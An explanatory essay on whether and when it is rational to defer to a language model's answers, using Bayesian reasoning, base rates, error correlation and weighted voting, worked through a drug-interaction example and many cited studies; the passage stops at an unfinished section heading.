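# Is It Rational to Defer to a Language Model That Is Right More Often Than Not?

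## What does it mean to defer to a language model?

A language model is a computer program, trained on very large amounts of text, that produces an answer to almost any question. ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude are the best-known products. People use them for homework, code, official forms and, increasingly, medical questions. Pew Research Center's *From Diagnoses to Treatments, Why Americans Use AI Chatbots for Health* reports a June 2026 survey of 3,488 US adults, in which 34% said they use chatbots for at least one health reason and 22% said they use them for information about treatments. KFF (2026), a health-policy research organisation, found that 29% of US adults used them monthly for health information, up from about 17% two years before. Of the adults KFF polled, 56% felt confident that they could tell whether health information from a chatbot was true.

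You defer to a language model when you let its answer settle what you believe or do, in place of your own judgement. If the model's answer differs from yours and you act on your own, you override it. The model's answers are often right and sometimes wrong, and a wrong one can read as smoothly as a right one, so you have to decide what to do with each answer you get.

The philosopher Adam Elga (2006), in *Reflection and Disagreement*, illustrates deference with a local weather forecaster. When he learns that she puts the chance of rain at 60%, he puts it at 60% too. He is trusting both her information and her judgement, meaning the way she reasons from that information, and either can be flawed. She may have all the data but draw silly conclusions from it because she is drunk, or she may be sober but not know that you have been seeding the clouds. Language models fail in both ways. Liu, Zhong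 and colleagues (2026), in *CIVI*, gave ten models a search tool and asked them about government services such as benefits and local rules. On average, 72.1% of a model's wrong answers came from missing information, because the model either had not searched or had not found the page with the answer. Most of the rest came from failing to use a page that the model had found.

Deferring to a model makes a difference only when you would have answered differently. *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* (Guo, Wu and colleagues, 2024) therefore defines a person's reliance on an AI system as the share of disagreements in which the person goes with the system. Someone whose answers match the model's nine times in ten may still never defer to it. The definition assumes that the person already had an answer, but many people ask a model because they have none. Their alternative to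 using the model is to guess, search or call someone.

### Three readings of "right more often than not"

"Right more often than not" can mean that the model is right on over half of all questions, that it is right more often than you are, or that it is right more often than you are on questions like the one you are asking now. All three are claims about accuracy, the share of a stated class of questions that a source answers correctly, but they have very different consequences.

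Knowing that a model is right on over half of questions doesn't settle whether you should defer to it, because you may be right more often. If you are right 95% of the time, always following a model that is right 90% of the time will make you less accurate. Liu and colleagues found that the best model in their test, Gemini 3.1 Pro, was right on 77.3% of 150 questions, while people were right on 92.7%, so a careful person would have done worse by always deferring to it. But they tested only five people, who had a search engine and as much time as they liked, and newer models have since overtaken Gemini 3.1 Pro. A person in a hurry with a current model might be less accurate than the model.

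Half can also be too high a bar. Suppose a question has five possible answers and you have no idea which is correct. A guess is right 20% of the time. A source that is right 40% of the time doubles your chances, even though it is wrong more often than not. The number 50% only looks special because so many questions are yes-or-no questions, where it is what a coin would score. (A source that was right on 40% of yes-or-no questions would be useful too, oddly enough. You could do the opposite of what it advised and be right 60% of the time.)

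In *Epistemic Democracy*, the political theorists Christian List and Robert Goodin (2001) prove a related result about voting. When there are several options, the correct one can be the most likely winner even if each voter is right well under half the time, as long as each voter is more likely to pick it than any particular wrong one. If errors are spread evenly over the wrong options, any chance of being right above 1/k is enough, where k is the number of options. In one of their five-option examples, each voter has a 35% chance of choosing correctly, and with 51 voters the correct option comes first 88% of the time. The group's higher accuracy comes from pooling independent votes, so it doesn't make a single answer from a source that is right 35% of the time any more reliable. Asking one model 51 times isn't equivalent to polling 51 independent voters, because the model may repeat the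 same mistake.

How the model's accuracy compares with yours is closer to what matters. Philosophers who write about expertise make the same distinction. Lange (2025), in *Epistemic Deference to AI*, treats expertise as passing an absolute threshold and authority as a relation between a source and a particular person. On that view, the same model can be an authority on medicines for a bus driver but not for a pharmacist. It can even be an authority for you on a busy morning but not on a free afternoon, because your own accuracy depends on how much work you are willing to put in.

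A model's average accuracy can mislead you about how well it will answer a particular question. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis et al., 2026) compared people with 18 recent models on elementary puzzles. People did worst on logical deduction, which the models nearly always solved. People found it easy to count objects and read text in pictures, but these were among the models' weakest tasks. Across 19 types of puzzle, the rank correlation between human and model accuracy was −0.64, where −1 would mean exactly opposite orders of difficulty. The researchers wrote the puzzles to trip up models, so the absolute scores of people and models are not comparable, but the order of difficulty is informative. Someone who knew only that a model was more accurate than them overall could make a serious mistake by trusting it to count the keys on a ring.

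Elga makes the general point with a case in which you and a friend judge the same question. You think you are equally good at it, but you know that your friend, unlike you, can't think straight in the heat, and today is hot. How reliable each of you is in these conditions should count, and your friend's overall ability is only a starting point. Reliability also depends on subject matter, since a friend may be as good as you at arithmetic but not at ethics.

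So the reading that bears on a decision is "right more often than you on questions like this one". But somebody has to say what "like this one" means. A question about a parking permit in Adelaide is a question about government, Australia, local rules and parking, and a model may have a different accuracy on each. Philosophers call this the reference class problem. Hájek argues in *The reference class problem is your problem too* that it affects every major interpretation of probability, including those that treat probabilities as degrees of belief.

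Narrowing the class of questions helps you predict whether a model will be right, but only up to a point. In *CIVI* the ten models averaged 65.6% on federal questions and 56.7% on local ones, so the level of government is somewhat informative. But a model's performance on one question can be a surprisingly poor guide to its performance on a very similar one. Kelly and colleagues wrote each puzzle in four nearly identical versions. When one of the twelve best models made any mistakes on a set of four, it usually made them on just one version and solved the other three on every attempt.

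### What you can do with an answer

You can follow a language model's answer, ignore it and keep your earlier view, or combine the two. If you combine them, a "yes" from the model might move you from thinking a claim unlikely to thinking it as likely as not. Philosophers disagree about whether a better source's answer should replace your own reasons or be added to them. You can also check the answer against something else, which takes time and may give a wrong result, or leave the question open.

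Few sources deserve to be followed no matter what they say. Elga would adopt his forecaster's confidence in snow, but if she were confident that it would rain eggplants, he would conclude that she had gone mad. Most sensible use of a model is therefore some form of selective deference, which means following it on some questions and not on others, by a rule that uses what you know about each question. One such rule is to follow the model on grammar but check its answers about tax.

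A person can suspend judgement about whether a mushroom is edible, but will still either eat it or not. Beliefs come in degrees and many actions don't, so even someone who carefully combines two opinions often ends up doing what one of them recommended. Combining them still shows how close the call was, and so whether checking would be worth the effort. Guo and colleagues deliberately leave the option of checking out of their framework, in which an ideal decision-maker picks either the human's answer or the machine's.

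### Probability before and after an answer

To choose well among these options, you need to know how likely the answer is to be right, and that depends on what you knew before you heard it. Metcalf's *Bayesianism* (2022) gives an example in which you draw a card from a shuffled deck and lay it face down. Four of the 52 cards are aces, so the probability that this one is an ace is 4/52, or about 7.7%. This is the prior probability, the one you hold before you see the evidence.

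Now suppose you learn that the card is a jack, queen, king or ace. Sixteen cards fit that description and four of them are aces, so the probability rises to 4/16, or 25%. This is the posterior probability. The general rule, in the form Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* gives it, is to divide the probability that both things are true by the probability of what you have learned:

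P(ace given court card or ace) = P(ace and court card or ace) / P(court card or ace) = (4/52) / (16/52) = 25%.

If you ask a language model whether a claim is true and it answers "yes", you learn only that it gave that answer, which it would sometimes do even if the claim were false. How much this should change your opinion depends on your prior and on how often the model answers "yes" when the claim is true and when it is false. Your own opinion is also evidence, and so is the fact that it differs from the model's answer. If the model states a confidence, that can count too, provided it is calibrated, meaning that it matches how often the model is right.

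### Expected loss

To decide what to do, you need both the probability of each outcome and its loss, a number for how bad it would be. The expected loss of an action is the sum of the losses in each possible case, each multiplied by the probability of that case. A rational choice is one with the lowest expected loss.

Carrying an umbrella is a small nuisance, say a loss of 1 whether or not it rains. Leaving it at home has a loss of 0 on a dry day and 10 on a wet one. If the chance of rain is 30%, leaving it has an expected loss of 0.3 × 10 = 3, compared with 1 for carrying it. Carrying it is therefore the better choice, even though you believe, correctly, that it probably won't rain. The break-even chance of rain is 10%, far below 50%.

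When a forecaster expects a dry day, you can believe the forecast but still take an umbrella, or you can also act on it and leave the umbrella at home. *Deference Done Better* (2021), a paper on the theory of trusting experts, connects belief and action with the slogan "deferring opinions is deferring decisions". On this view, you defer to someone when you would rather make your decisions with their probabilities than with your own. This requires more than agreeing with their best guess, because the decision to take an umbrella depends on whether the chance of rain is 5% or 30%, and "probably dry" covers both.

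### Judging a policy and judging a single answer

Deferring to a language model can mean always following it or following it on a particular answer. You judge the policy of always following it by how well it does on average over all the questions you will ask. When you decide whether to follow the model on one answer, you should use everything you know about that case.

An invented example shows how much these can differ. Half of a person's questions are about national tax law, where the model is right 95% of the time and the person 60%. The other half are about their town's rules, where the model is right 65% of the time and the person 85%.

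| Policy | Tax law | Town rules | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always follow the model | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| Always use your own answer | 60% | 85% | 72.5% |
| Model on tax, yourself on the town | 95% | 85% | 90% |

Someone who must either always follow the model or always use their own judgement should follow the model. But they can do better if they can see what each question is about and choose case by case, and it would then be a mistake to follow the model on town rules just because it is more accurate overall. Guo and colleagues build their framework on this difference. Their baseline is the better of the two fixed policies, and their benchmark is the best anyone could do by choosing case by case with the information available. If the person knows only each question's subject, the benchmark here is ten percentage points above the baseline, which is the most that judging individual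 cases can add.

An answer can also be so implausible that it is evidence of a mistake. In a case Elga borrows from the philosopher David Christensen, you and a friend split the bill for a modest dinner. You calculate $28 each and your friend calculates $280. You can still think your friend is as good at arithmetic as you are and be fairly sure that your friend made the mistake this time. But your friend may find your answer just as absurd. Elga proposes asking how likely you would have thought you were to be right, before doing the sum, if you had known only that you would disagree and how each of you would react.

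A model's published score is evidence about the policy of deferring to it, but how well the score predicts whether one answer is right is less clear. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, treat the difficulty of estimating one individual's probability as separate from the problems that arise when statistical tools produce predictions in bulk. Wording alone can make the score a worse guide to your question, since you will almost never type it in the words the testers used. *Revealing what benchmark scores hide* (2026) reports that a model sometimes succeeds on a test question as written but fails on most equivalent wordings, and that the reverse also happens.

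### Two medicines

A person asks a language model whether two medicines are harmful when taken together. The answer is either yes or no. On questions of this kind, the model is right 90% of the time, and the person, who knows a little about medicines, is right 70% of the time without help. So on these questions the model is right more often than not, and right more often than the person.

The 90% and the 70% are assumptions, and real figures vary considerably with the exact task. *Evaluating a large language model (ChatGPT-5) for detecting potential drug–drug interactions* (Ceylan, Ekin and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5, as of September 2025, with a standard interaction checker on the drug lists of intensive-care patients. Among 84 patients for whom the checker had found a serious interaction, the two severity ratings matched in 65.5% of cases. The model raised 726 alerts in all, and the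 checker listed no interaction for 349 of them. The checker can be wrong, so some of these disagreements may not be the model's mistakes. GPT-5 is also well behind current models.

Models have done much better on other questions about medicines, so no single accuracy figure fits them all. *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* reports mean accuracy of 92.7% for Microsoft's Copilot and 97.6% for Gemini on four common patient questions about 20 cancer drugs. Accuracy also varies with the form of the question. The older models in *Drug-drug interaction identification using large language models* scored between 50% and 61% when asked about a pair of drugs, and between 82% and 87% when asked to find the one interaction among three.

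The 90% and 70% figures don't determine how common harmful pairs are among the pairs people ask about, or whether the model's errors are mostly missed dangers or mostly false alarms. They also don't determine whether the model and the person make mistakes on the same pairs. Missing a dangerous combination could put someone in hospital, while a false alarm might only lead to an unnecessary call to the pharmacist. The person could also have asked the pharmacist in the first place.

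## When you and the model disagree, who is more likely to be right?

Suppose you think the two medicines are safe together and the model answers that they are harmful. On questions of this kind, the model is right 90% of the time and you are right 70% of the time, so the model is more likely to be right. But its chance of being right about this pair may not be 90%, because your disagreement is also evidence. How much that evidence matters depends on how often you and the model make the same mistakes.

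### The accuracy gap

On any question, you may both be right, you may both be wrong, or only one of you may be right. The model's accuracy is the share of questions on which both of you are right plus the share on which only the model is. Your accuracy is the share on which both of you are right plus the share on which only you are. If you subtract one from the other, the part you have in common cancels:

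P(only the model is right) − P(only you are right) = model's accuracy − your accuracy.

For the medicines, the model's accuracy is 20 percentage points higher than yours, so in every 100 questions there are, on average, 20 more that only the model gets right than that only you do. This holds whatever causes the errors, however often you and the model are wrong on the same question, and even when a question has more than two possible answers.

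The same arithmetic holds in real data. In *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) put 3,957 questions to people and to language models, including questions about whether an AI system was being deceptive. The most common answer among three people was right on 62.5% of questions, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet was right on 65.3%, a difference of 2.8 points. Only Sonnet was right on 15.5% of questions, and only the people were right on 12.7%, which is also a difference of 2.8 points.

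On the medicines, always following the model would therefore correct 20 more of your answers in every hundred than it would spoil, so it beats never following the model. You can't defend ignoring a more accurate source by pointing out that it is sometimes wrong, because you are wrong more often. (This counts a missed danger and a false alarm as equally bad.)

### How sure to be

When you and the model disagree, the more accurate of you is more likely to be right, but the accuracy gap alone doesn't determine how much more likely. The simplest assumption is that your errors and the model's are independent, meaning that the model is no more likely to be wrong on the pairs you get wrong than on the pairs you get right. Then you are both right on 0.9 × 0.7 = 63% of pairs, only the model is right on 0.9 × 0.3 = 27%, only you are right on 0.1 × 0.7 = 7%, and you are both wrong on 3%.

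You therefore disagree on 34% of questions, and the model is right in 27/34 of those cases, or 79%. You agree on the other 66%, and your shared answer is right in 63/66 of those cases, or 95%. A disagreement should lower your confidence in the model's answer from 90% to 79%, but the model is still almost four times as likely to be right as you are.

The 79% is an average over all your disagreements. It applies to this one, in which the model answered "harmful" and you thought "safe", if neither of you makes more mistakes on one kind of pair than on the other, and if harmful and safe pairs are equally common, which they rarely are in practice.

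If the errors aren't independent, the figures change. With the two accuracies fixed at 90% and 70%, these are the possible extremes for a yes-or-no question, with independence in between:

| | No shared errors | Independent errors | Most shared errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both right | 60% | 63% | 70% |
| Only the model right | 30% | 27% | 20% |
| Only you right | 10% | 7% | 0% |
| Both wrong | 0% | 3% | 10% |
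| You disagree | 40% | 34% | 20% |
| Model right when you disagree | 75% | 79% | 100% |
| Shared answer right when you agree | 100% | 95% | 87.5% |

When you disagree, the model is more likely to be right in every column. But the more errors you share, the less reassuring its agreement is. In the last column, the model makes only mistakes that you also make, so you would never gain by overriding it, yet one in eight of the answers you agree on is wrong.

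For yes-or-no questions there is a convenient formula:

P(model right, given that you disagree) = 1/2 + (accuracy gap) / (2 × how often you disagree).

You can count disagreements without knowing any of the correct answers. If you and the model disagreed on 25% of pairs, the model would be right in 90% of those disagreements. If the accuracy gap is small and you disagree often, the model's advantage in each disagreement is much smaller. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet was right in only 55% of the cases where exactly one of Sonnet and the people was right.

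Ben-Yashar and Nitzan point out in *Are Two Better than One?* that two voters who toss a coin whenever they disagree have a joint accuracy exactly equal to the average of their individual accuracies. If you and the model did this for the medicines, you would be right 80% of the time, ten points less than if you always followed the model.

### Weighing the votes

You can reach the same figures with odds, which are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it is false. The odds that the medicines are harmful start out even. The model is nine times as likely to answer "harmful" when they are harmful as when they are safe, so its answer raises the odds to 9 to 1. Your own answer, "safe", divides the odds by 7/3, because you are right seven times for every three times you are wrong. The result is 27 to 7, or a 79% chance that the medicines are harmful. If you had also answered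 "harmful", the odds would be 21 to 1, or 95%.

Taking logarithms turns the multiplication into addition, so each answer becomes a vote with a weight. For a source that is right with probability p, the weight is

w = ln(p / (1 − p)).

A source that is right half the time has a weight of 0. The weight rises to 0.85 at 70% accuracy, 2.20 at 90% and 4.60 at 99%. You add up the weights for "yes" and the weights for "no", and go with the larger total. No other way of combining the votes is right more often if the sources' errors are independent, the two answers are equally likely beforehand, and you know how accurate each source is. Nitzan and Paroush (1982) showed this in *Optimal Decision Rules in Uncertain Dichotomous Choice Situations*, as did Shapley and Grofman (1984) in *Optimizing group judgmental accuracy in the presence of interdependencies*.

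Shapley and Grofman describe a group in which two people are each right 90% of the time and three are each right 60% of the time. A simple majority vote of all five is right 87.7% of the time, less often than either of the two best members alone. The weighted vote is right 92.7% of the time. It lets the two best members decide when they agree and the other three break the tie when they don't.

With only two voters, the model's weight of 2.20 is always larger than your 0.85, so the weighted vote always follows the model and is right 90% of the time, the same as the model alone. If your reliability is fixed at 70%, you are what game theorists call a dummy, a voter who can never affect the result. Your opinion still changes how sure you can be of the model's answer, from 95% when you agree with it to 79% when you don't, and that could determine whether you ring the pharmacist. But it can't make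 "safe" the more likely answer when the model answers "harmful".

Several people who agree can outweigh the model. If a friend who is also right 70% of the time agrees with you, the total against the model is 1.69, which is still too low. A second such friend raises it to 2.54, which is enough. If all three of you had independently concluded that the medicines were safe, you would have a 59% chance of being right.

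In practice you have to estimate how accurate each source is. Berend and Kontorovich, in *Consistency of weighted majority votes*, show that relying on these estimates can go badly wrong when samples are small. If you test the model on ten pairs and it gets them all right, its estimated accuracy is 100%, so its weight is infinite and no number of people could outvote it. One remedy is to start with a prior over the model's accuracy. If the prior treats every level of accuracy as equally likely, ten correct answers out of ten give a weight of ln 11, or 2.40, about what you would give a source that is right 92% of the time.

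### When you feel sure

Your 70% is also an average. You may have taken one of the medicines for years and remember exactly what your doctor said about combining it with the other, while for another pair you are almost guessing. If you are right more often when you feel more confident, your vote should carry more weight in those cases.

Suppose that when you feel as sure as you do now, you are right 95% of the time. Your weight is then 2.94, more than the model's 2.20. The odds are 19 to 9 in your favour, so you are right in 68% of such disagreements. You should therefore override the model, even though it is far more accurate than you overall.

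Suppose you and the model both answer 600 questions. You feel sure about 200 of them and get 95% of those right. You feel unsure about the other 400 and get 57.5% right, so your overall accuracy is 70%. The model is right 90% of the time in both groups, and within each group its errors are independent of yours.

| | You feel sure | You feel unsure | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions | 200 | 400 | 600 |
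| Disagreements | 28 | 176 | 204 |
| You are right | 19 | 23 | 42 |
| The model is right | 9 | 153 | 162 |

You get 540 questions right if you always follow the model, and 550 if you override it only when you feel sure. This small gain comes from 28 of the 204 disagreements. In the other 176, you would be right only 13% of the time, so you would do much worse by overriding the model every time you disagreed than by never overriding it.

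The accuracy-gap formula applies within each column as well as to the total. On the questions where you feel sure, overriding the model improves your accuracy if you are right more often than it is, however your errors are correlated. Here the model is right on 90% of those questions, so you would need to be right on more than 90%. If you were right only 85% of the time when you felt sure, you would be right in 39% of those disagreements and should follow the model.

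Yáñez, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence-weighted integration of human and machine judgments for superior decision-making*, found this effect with neuroscientists. They showed 171 experts two versions of a research abstract, one with altered results, and asked which was real and how confident they were. Three versions of Llama 2, a language model from 2023, did the same task more accurately than the experts. But when the researchers weighted each answer by its confidence, adding a human's answer to the models' answers improved accuracy in every combination they tried. When they gave every answer from a given source the same confidence, adding a human no longer reliably helped. Confidence made no such difference in their other task, in which people and older image-recognition programs sorted noisy pictures into 16 categories.

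### What average accuracy can justify

A model's higher average accuracy is a good reason to prefer always following it to never following it, but it doesn't show that always following it is better than using a good rule for when to override it. Such a rule can improve on the model's accuracy by at most the share of questions that only you get right. For the medicines, that is 7 percentage points, so someone who somehow knew exactly when to override the model would be right 97% of the time.

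Real selective rules capture some of this at best. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) had people and an AI system check the accuracy of 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini. The AI was right on 87.7% of them, and the people's majority vote was right on 80.6%. The researchers used the people's verdict on the 280 sentences where the AI was least confident, and the AI's verdict on the rest. On those 280 sentences the people were right 71.3% of the time and the AI 60.5%, so overall accuracy rose to 89.3%. The researchers chose the cut-off after seeing which ones worked best, which probably inflates the result a little, but a range of other cut-offs also beat the AI alone.

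Other attempts have gained almost nothing. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI's GPT-5-mini was right on 68.9% of questions and people were right on 49.9%. People were right and the model wrong on only 8.9% of questions, partly because many of the questions the model got wrong were also hard for people. The best rule for choosing between their answers was right on 69.3%, 0.4 points more than the model alone. Shi and colleagues had more room for improvement, since perfect selection would have raised accuracy from 65.3% to 78.0%. But across the 260 combinations they tried of data sets, confidence measures and pairings of people with models, even the best rule for each averaged 0.3 points below the better of the two sources. These were mechanical rules for choosing between recorded answers, and people deciding for themselves when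 to override a model may do better or worse.

### Where the assumptions fail

The 68% in the example depends on the model being right 90% of the time even on the questions where you feel sure. That may be false, because a question that is easy for you may be easy for the model too. Suppose the model is right 97% of the time when you feel sure and 86.5% of the time when you don't. Its overall accuracy is still 90%, and you are still right 95% of the time when you feel sure. But when you feel sure and the model disagrees, you would be right only 37% of the time. Overriding the model whenever you felt sure would give you 536 correct answers, compared with 540 if you always deferred to it.

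Peng, Garg and Kleinberg (2024) prove a general version of this in *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration*. Suppose two perfectly calibrated parties give probabilities for yes-or-no questions, and a fixed rule turns their two probabilities into a verdict. Unless the rule practically always sides with the same party, it will be less accurate than the worse of the two in some situations. The one safe exception is to side with a party that is completely certain, since a calibrated party is never wrong when it is certain. Being 95% sure isn't enough, because you may tend to be wrong in the very cases where the other party disagrees. To do better, you need either independent errors or a record of your answers, the model's answers and the correct answers to the same questions. Such a record would be more useful than a separate score for each of you.

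A person's errors and a model's errors are often not independent, because some questions are harder than others. In the study by Shi and colleagues, Sonnet and the people were both wrong on 22% of questions, compared with about 13% if their errors had been independent. The correlation between their errors was 0.41, where 0 means no relationship and 1 means they always failed together. *Can You Trust What You See?* (2026) reports weaker correlations, between 0.26 and 0.34, for people and models trying to detect AI-generated images in legal evidence. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that different models' errors are also correlated with each other, so three models that agree shouldn't count as much as three independent people.

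Errors can also come from a shared source. If you and the model both relied on the same out-of-date leaflet about the medicines, your agreement adds little evidence beyond the leaflet itself. Shapley and Grofman suggest grouping voters whose errors are related into blocs, working out each bloc's answer and accuracy, and then weighting each bloc as a single voter. They also describe an extreme case in which one of three advisers is always wrong, but you don't know which, so if all three agree, their answer must be wrong.

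The shared errors that are easiest to avoid are the ones you pick up from the model's answer. When people in the study by Shi and colleagues saw up to three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons, their overall accuracy hardly changed, at 61.7% compared with 62.5% without them. But on the questions that Sonnet got wrong when it answered alone, people's accuracy was 20.6% with the candidate answers and 36.7% without them. The obvious explanation is that people adopted some of the model's mistakes, though the researchers didn't design this comparison to establish cause and effect. Your opinion is more useful as separate evidence if you form it before you read the model's.

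## How do base rates change what an answer is worth?

The 79% chance that the model is right about your two medicines holds only if harmful and safe pairs are equally common. If only one pair in a hundred is harmful, and the model answers "harmful" while you think "safe", the chance of harm is about 4%. You and the model are as accurate as before, but the base rate is lower. The base rate is how often something is true among cases of this kind, before you hear any answer.

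### A thousand pairs of medicines

A single accuracy figure combines sensitivity, the share of harmful pairs that the model labels harmful, and specificity, the share of safe pairs that it labels safe. Suppose both are 90%.

Take 1,000 pairs, of which 1%, or 10, are harmful. The model flags 9 of them. It also wrongly flags 10% of the 990 safe pairs, which is 99. So it answers "harmful" 108 times and is right 9 times, or 8% of the time. It answers "safe" for the other 892 pairs and is right about 891 of them, or 99.9%. The same count at other base rates gives:

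| Base rate | Harmful pairs flagged | Safe pairs flagged | "Harmful" is right | "Safe" is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 450 of 500 | 50 of 500 | 90% | 90% |
| 10% | 90 of 100 | 90 of 900 | 50% | 98.8% |
| 1% | 9 of 10 | 99 of 990 | 8% | 99.9% |

The model is 90% accurate in every row. Bayes' theorem puts the same calculation into one formula:

P(harmful given the answer "harmful") = (sensitivity × base rate) / (sensitivity × base rate + (1 − specificity) × (1 − base rate)).

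At a base rate of 1%, this is 0.009 / (0.009 + 0.099), or 8%.

Psychologists call counts like those in the table natural frequencies, and they make the base rate easy to see. Even professionals often neglect the base rate when they interpret a test result. *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI* (2025) gives the example of breast cancer screening with a sensitivity of 80%, a specificity of 90% and a base rate of 1%. Only about 7% of women who test positive once have cancer, but physicians asked for that figure often give the sensitivity instead.

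At a base rate of 1%, you should believe the model when it answers "safe" but not when it answers "harmful". A "harmful" answer still matters, because it raises the chance of harm from 1% to 8%. That may be enough to justify calling the pharmacist if a missed danger is much worse than a false alarm.

When sensitivity and specificity are equal, a "harmful" answer is more likely to be right than wrong only if the base rate is higher than the model's error rate. If the model is wrong 10% of the time, for example, more than 10% of cases must actually be harmful.

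If sensitivity and specificity differ, the model's accuracy also changes with the base rate. For example, two models could both be 90% accurate when half the pairs are harmful. The first flags 98% of harmful pairs and clears 82% of safe ones, while the second flags 82% and clears 98%. Where 1% of pairs are harmful, the first model is 82% accurate and its "harmful" answers are right 5% of the time. The second is 98% accurate and its "harmful" answers are right 29% of the time. When harm is rare, false alarms affect these figures far more than missed harmful pairs do, because nearly all pairs are safe.

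You will seldom know the base rate exactly. If it could be anywhere from 1% to 5%, a "harmful" answer from the original model is right between 8% and 32% of the time. A "safe" answer is right at least 99.4% of the time, so you can rely on it without knowing the base rate precisely. The base rate also depends on which pairs of medicines you count. People don't ask about pairs at random, and if you are asking because a leaflet warned you, the base rate that applies is the one for pairs with such warnings.

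### The best constant answer

If 1% of pairs are harmful, answering "safe" every time is 99% accurate. That is higher than the model's 90%, but it is useless because it misses all ten harmful pairs in a thousand. The model's answers divide the thousand into 892 pairs that are almost certainly safe and 108 that include nine of the ten harmful ones, so someone who checked only the 108 would find those nine.

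An accuracy figure therefore means little until you compare it with the accuracy you would get by giving the same answer to every question, using whichever answer is right most often. A source with higher accuracy than that must be using some information about individual cases. A source with lower accuracy can still be useful, as the model is here, but you need its sensitivity and specificity to see this. Always answering "safe" has a specificity of 100% and a sensitivity of 0%.

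In *Syndromic Analysis of Sepsis Cohorts Using Large Language Models*, Pak, Kanjilal and colleagues (2025) had Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024, list patients' symptoms from hospital admission notes. For 303 notes, they compared its lists with a physician's, counting each of 404 possible symptoms as present or absent. The model was 99.3% accurate. But only about 1.1% of the possible symptoms were present, so a program that marked every symptom absent would have been about 98.9% accurate.

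The model's other figures are more informative than its 99.3% accuracy. Its specificity was 99.6%, but its sensitivity was only 69.7%, and when it listed a symptom, the physician agreed 68.4% of the time. When Pak and colleagues compared two physicians in the same way, the sensitivity was also 69.7%, and when one listed a symptom, the other agreed 76.6% of the time. The model was thus nearly as good as a second physician, which you couldn't have learned from its accuracy alone.

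A model's probabilities can also be compared with the base rate. Li, Li and Cong (2026), in *Can LLMs Predict the Future?*, asked six models for the probability of "yes" on 3,000 questions from Polymarket, a betting site, without letting them search for information. They scored each model by the average squared gap between its probability and the outcome, with 1 for "yes" and 0 for "no", so lower is better. Always answering 50% scores 0.25. On questions that resolved from the end of June 2025, always answering with the overall share of "yes" outcomes scored about 0.216.

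Four Claude models from 2025 scored between 0.183 and 0.192, which is 11% to 15% less error than the constant forecast. Qwen 7B, a small model from 2024, scored 0.234. That is better than always answering 50%, but you would have done better to ignore the model and give the base rate. The constant forecast was slightly harder to beat than it looks, because it used the exact share of "yes" outcomes, which nobody could have known in advance.

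### Has the model already used the base rate?

As before, a "harmful" answer from the model multiplies the odds of harm by 9, which is sensitivity / (1 − specificity). A "safe" answer multiplies them by 1/9, which is (1 − sensitivity) / specificity. These multipliers, called likelihood ratios, measure how strong the evidence is apart from the base rate. *Five Decades of Infusion Testing in Idiopathic Normal-Pressure Hydrocephalus*, a medical review, describes them as largely independent of how common a disease is, so doctors can use them in different clinical settings.

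When a model answers yes or no, you have to supply the base rate yourself. If 1% of pairs are harmful, the odds of harm start at 1 to 99, and a "harmful" answer raises them to 9 to 99, or 8%. But a model that gives a probability may have already included the base rate. If it reports an 8% chance of harm because it started from 1%, and you apply the 1% again, you will get odds of about 1 to 1,089 and underestimate the probability of harm by a factor of roughly ninety.

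You can also make the opposite mistake. A model might report 90% because the evidence favours harm by nine to one, without accounting for how rare harmful pairs are. If you take the 90% as the chance of harm, you overestimate it by a factor of eleven. You can't tell from the number alone whether it accounts for the base rate, but you can ask the model what base rate it used and how much the evidence changed its estimate.

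Asking for a yes or no avoids double counting only if you know the model's sensitivity and specificity for your wording of the question. If you mention that harmful pairs are very rare, the model may answer "harmful" less often. It would then miss more harmful pairs and raise fewer false alarms than it did in testing.

*MoBayes* (2026) compares a language model working alone as a doctor with a system that keeps evidence separate from base rates. The system uses tables of how strongly each symptom is associated with each disease, regardless of how common the disease is. Across 49 diseases, the system performed nearly the same on common, medium and rare ones, while the language model did much worse on rare ones. The paper attributes this to the model giving too much probability to diseases that appear more often in its training text.

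A model can do worse on rare diseases even when it uses base rates correctly. A doctor who does the same needs stronger evidence before diagnosing a rare disease, and so will miss a larger share of rare cases. The errors would be a fault if the model's implicit base rates were wrong, and they could easily be, because how often people write about a disease is not the same as how often patients have it.

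### Correcting for a changed base rate

Suppose researchers test a model on medicine pairs, half of them harmful, and find that when it gives an 80% chance of harm, 80% of those pairs are harmful, or four harmful pairs for every safe one. You then use the model where only 5% of pairs are harmful. Safe pairs are now 19 times as common relative to harmful ones as they were in the test, so the pairs scored at 80% include four harmful ones for every 19 safe ones. The chance that a pair with that score is harmful is therefore 4/23, or about 17%.

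The general correction is

new odds = stated odds × (odds at the new base rate / odds at the old base rate).

Here the calculation is 4 × (1/19) / 1 = 4/19. It requires both the base rate in the test and your own, and test sets often have a much higher proportion of rare cases than ordinary life does.

For example, *LLM-AR* (2025) describes a system that uses a language model to predict from founders' traits which start-ups will succeed. Its predictions of success were right 59.5% of the time. But 10% of the companies in the data were successes, compared with 1.9% in reality, so the paper advises interpreting the result cautiously. Adjusting for the real success rate lowers the 59.5% to about 20%. This is still more than ten times the base rate, so the system could be valuable to an investor, but about four of every five companies it picked would fail.

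Correcting for the base rate with Bayes' theorem can be very accurate when its assumptions hold. *Prevalence Determines Precision* (2026) reports a test of one automatic detector on three pools of data. In the two pools where the detector's target made up 100% and 82% of cases, its positive results were right 95.5% of the time on average. In the third pool, where the target made up 10.5% of cases, they were right only 18.3% of the time, close to the 17.7% calculated with Bayes' theorem. That calculation used the detector's measured sensitivity in the third pool, which someone deploying it there for the first time wouldn't have known.

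The formula assumes that only the mix of cases has changed, and that harmful and safe pairs are each as easy to recognise as they were in the test. If the test used well-known interactions from textbooks and you are asking about obscure ones, the model's sensitivity may be lower, and adjusting for the base rate won't correct for that.

### Do language models use base rates correctly?

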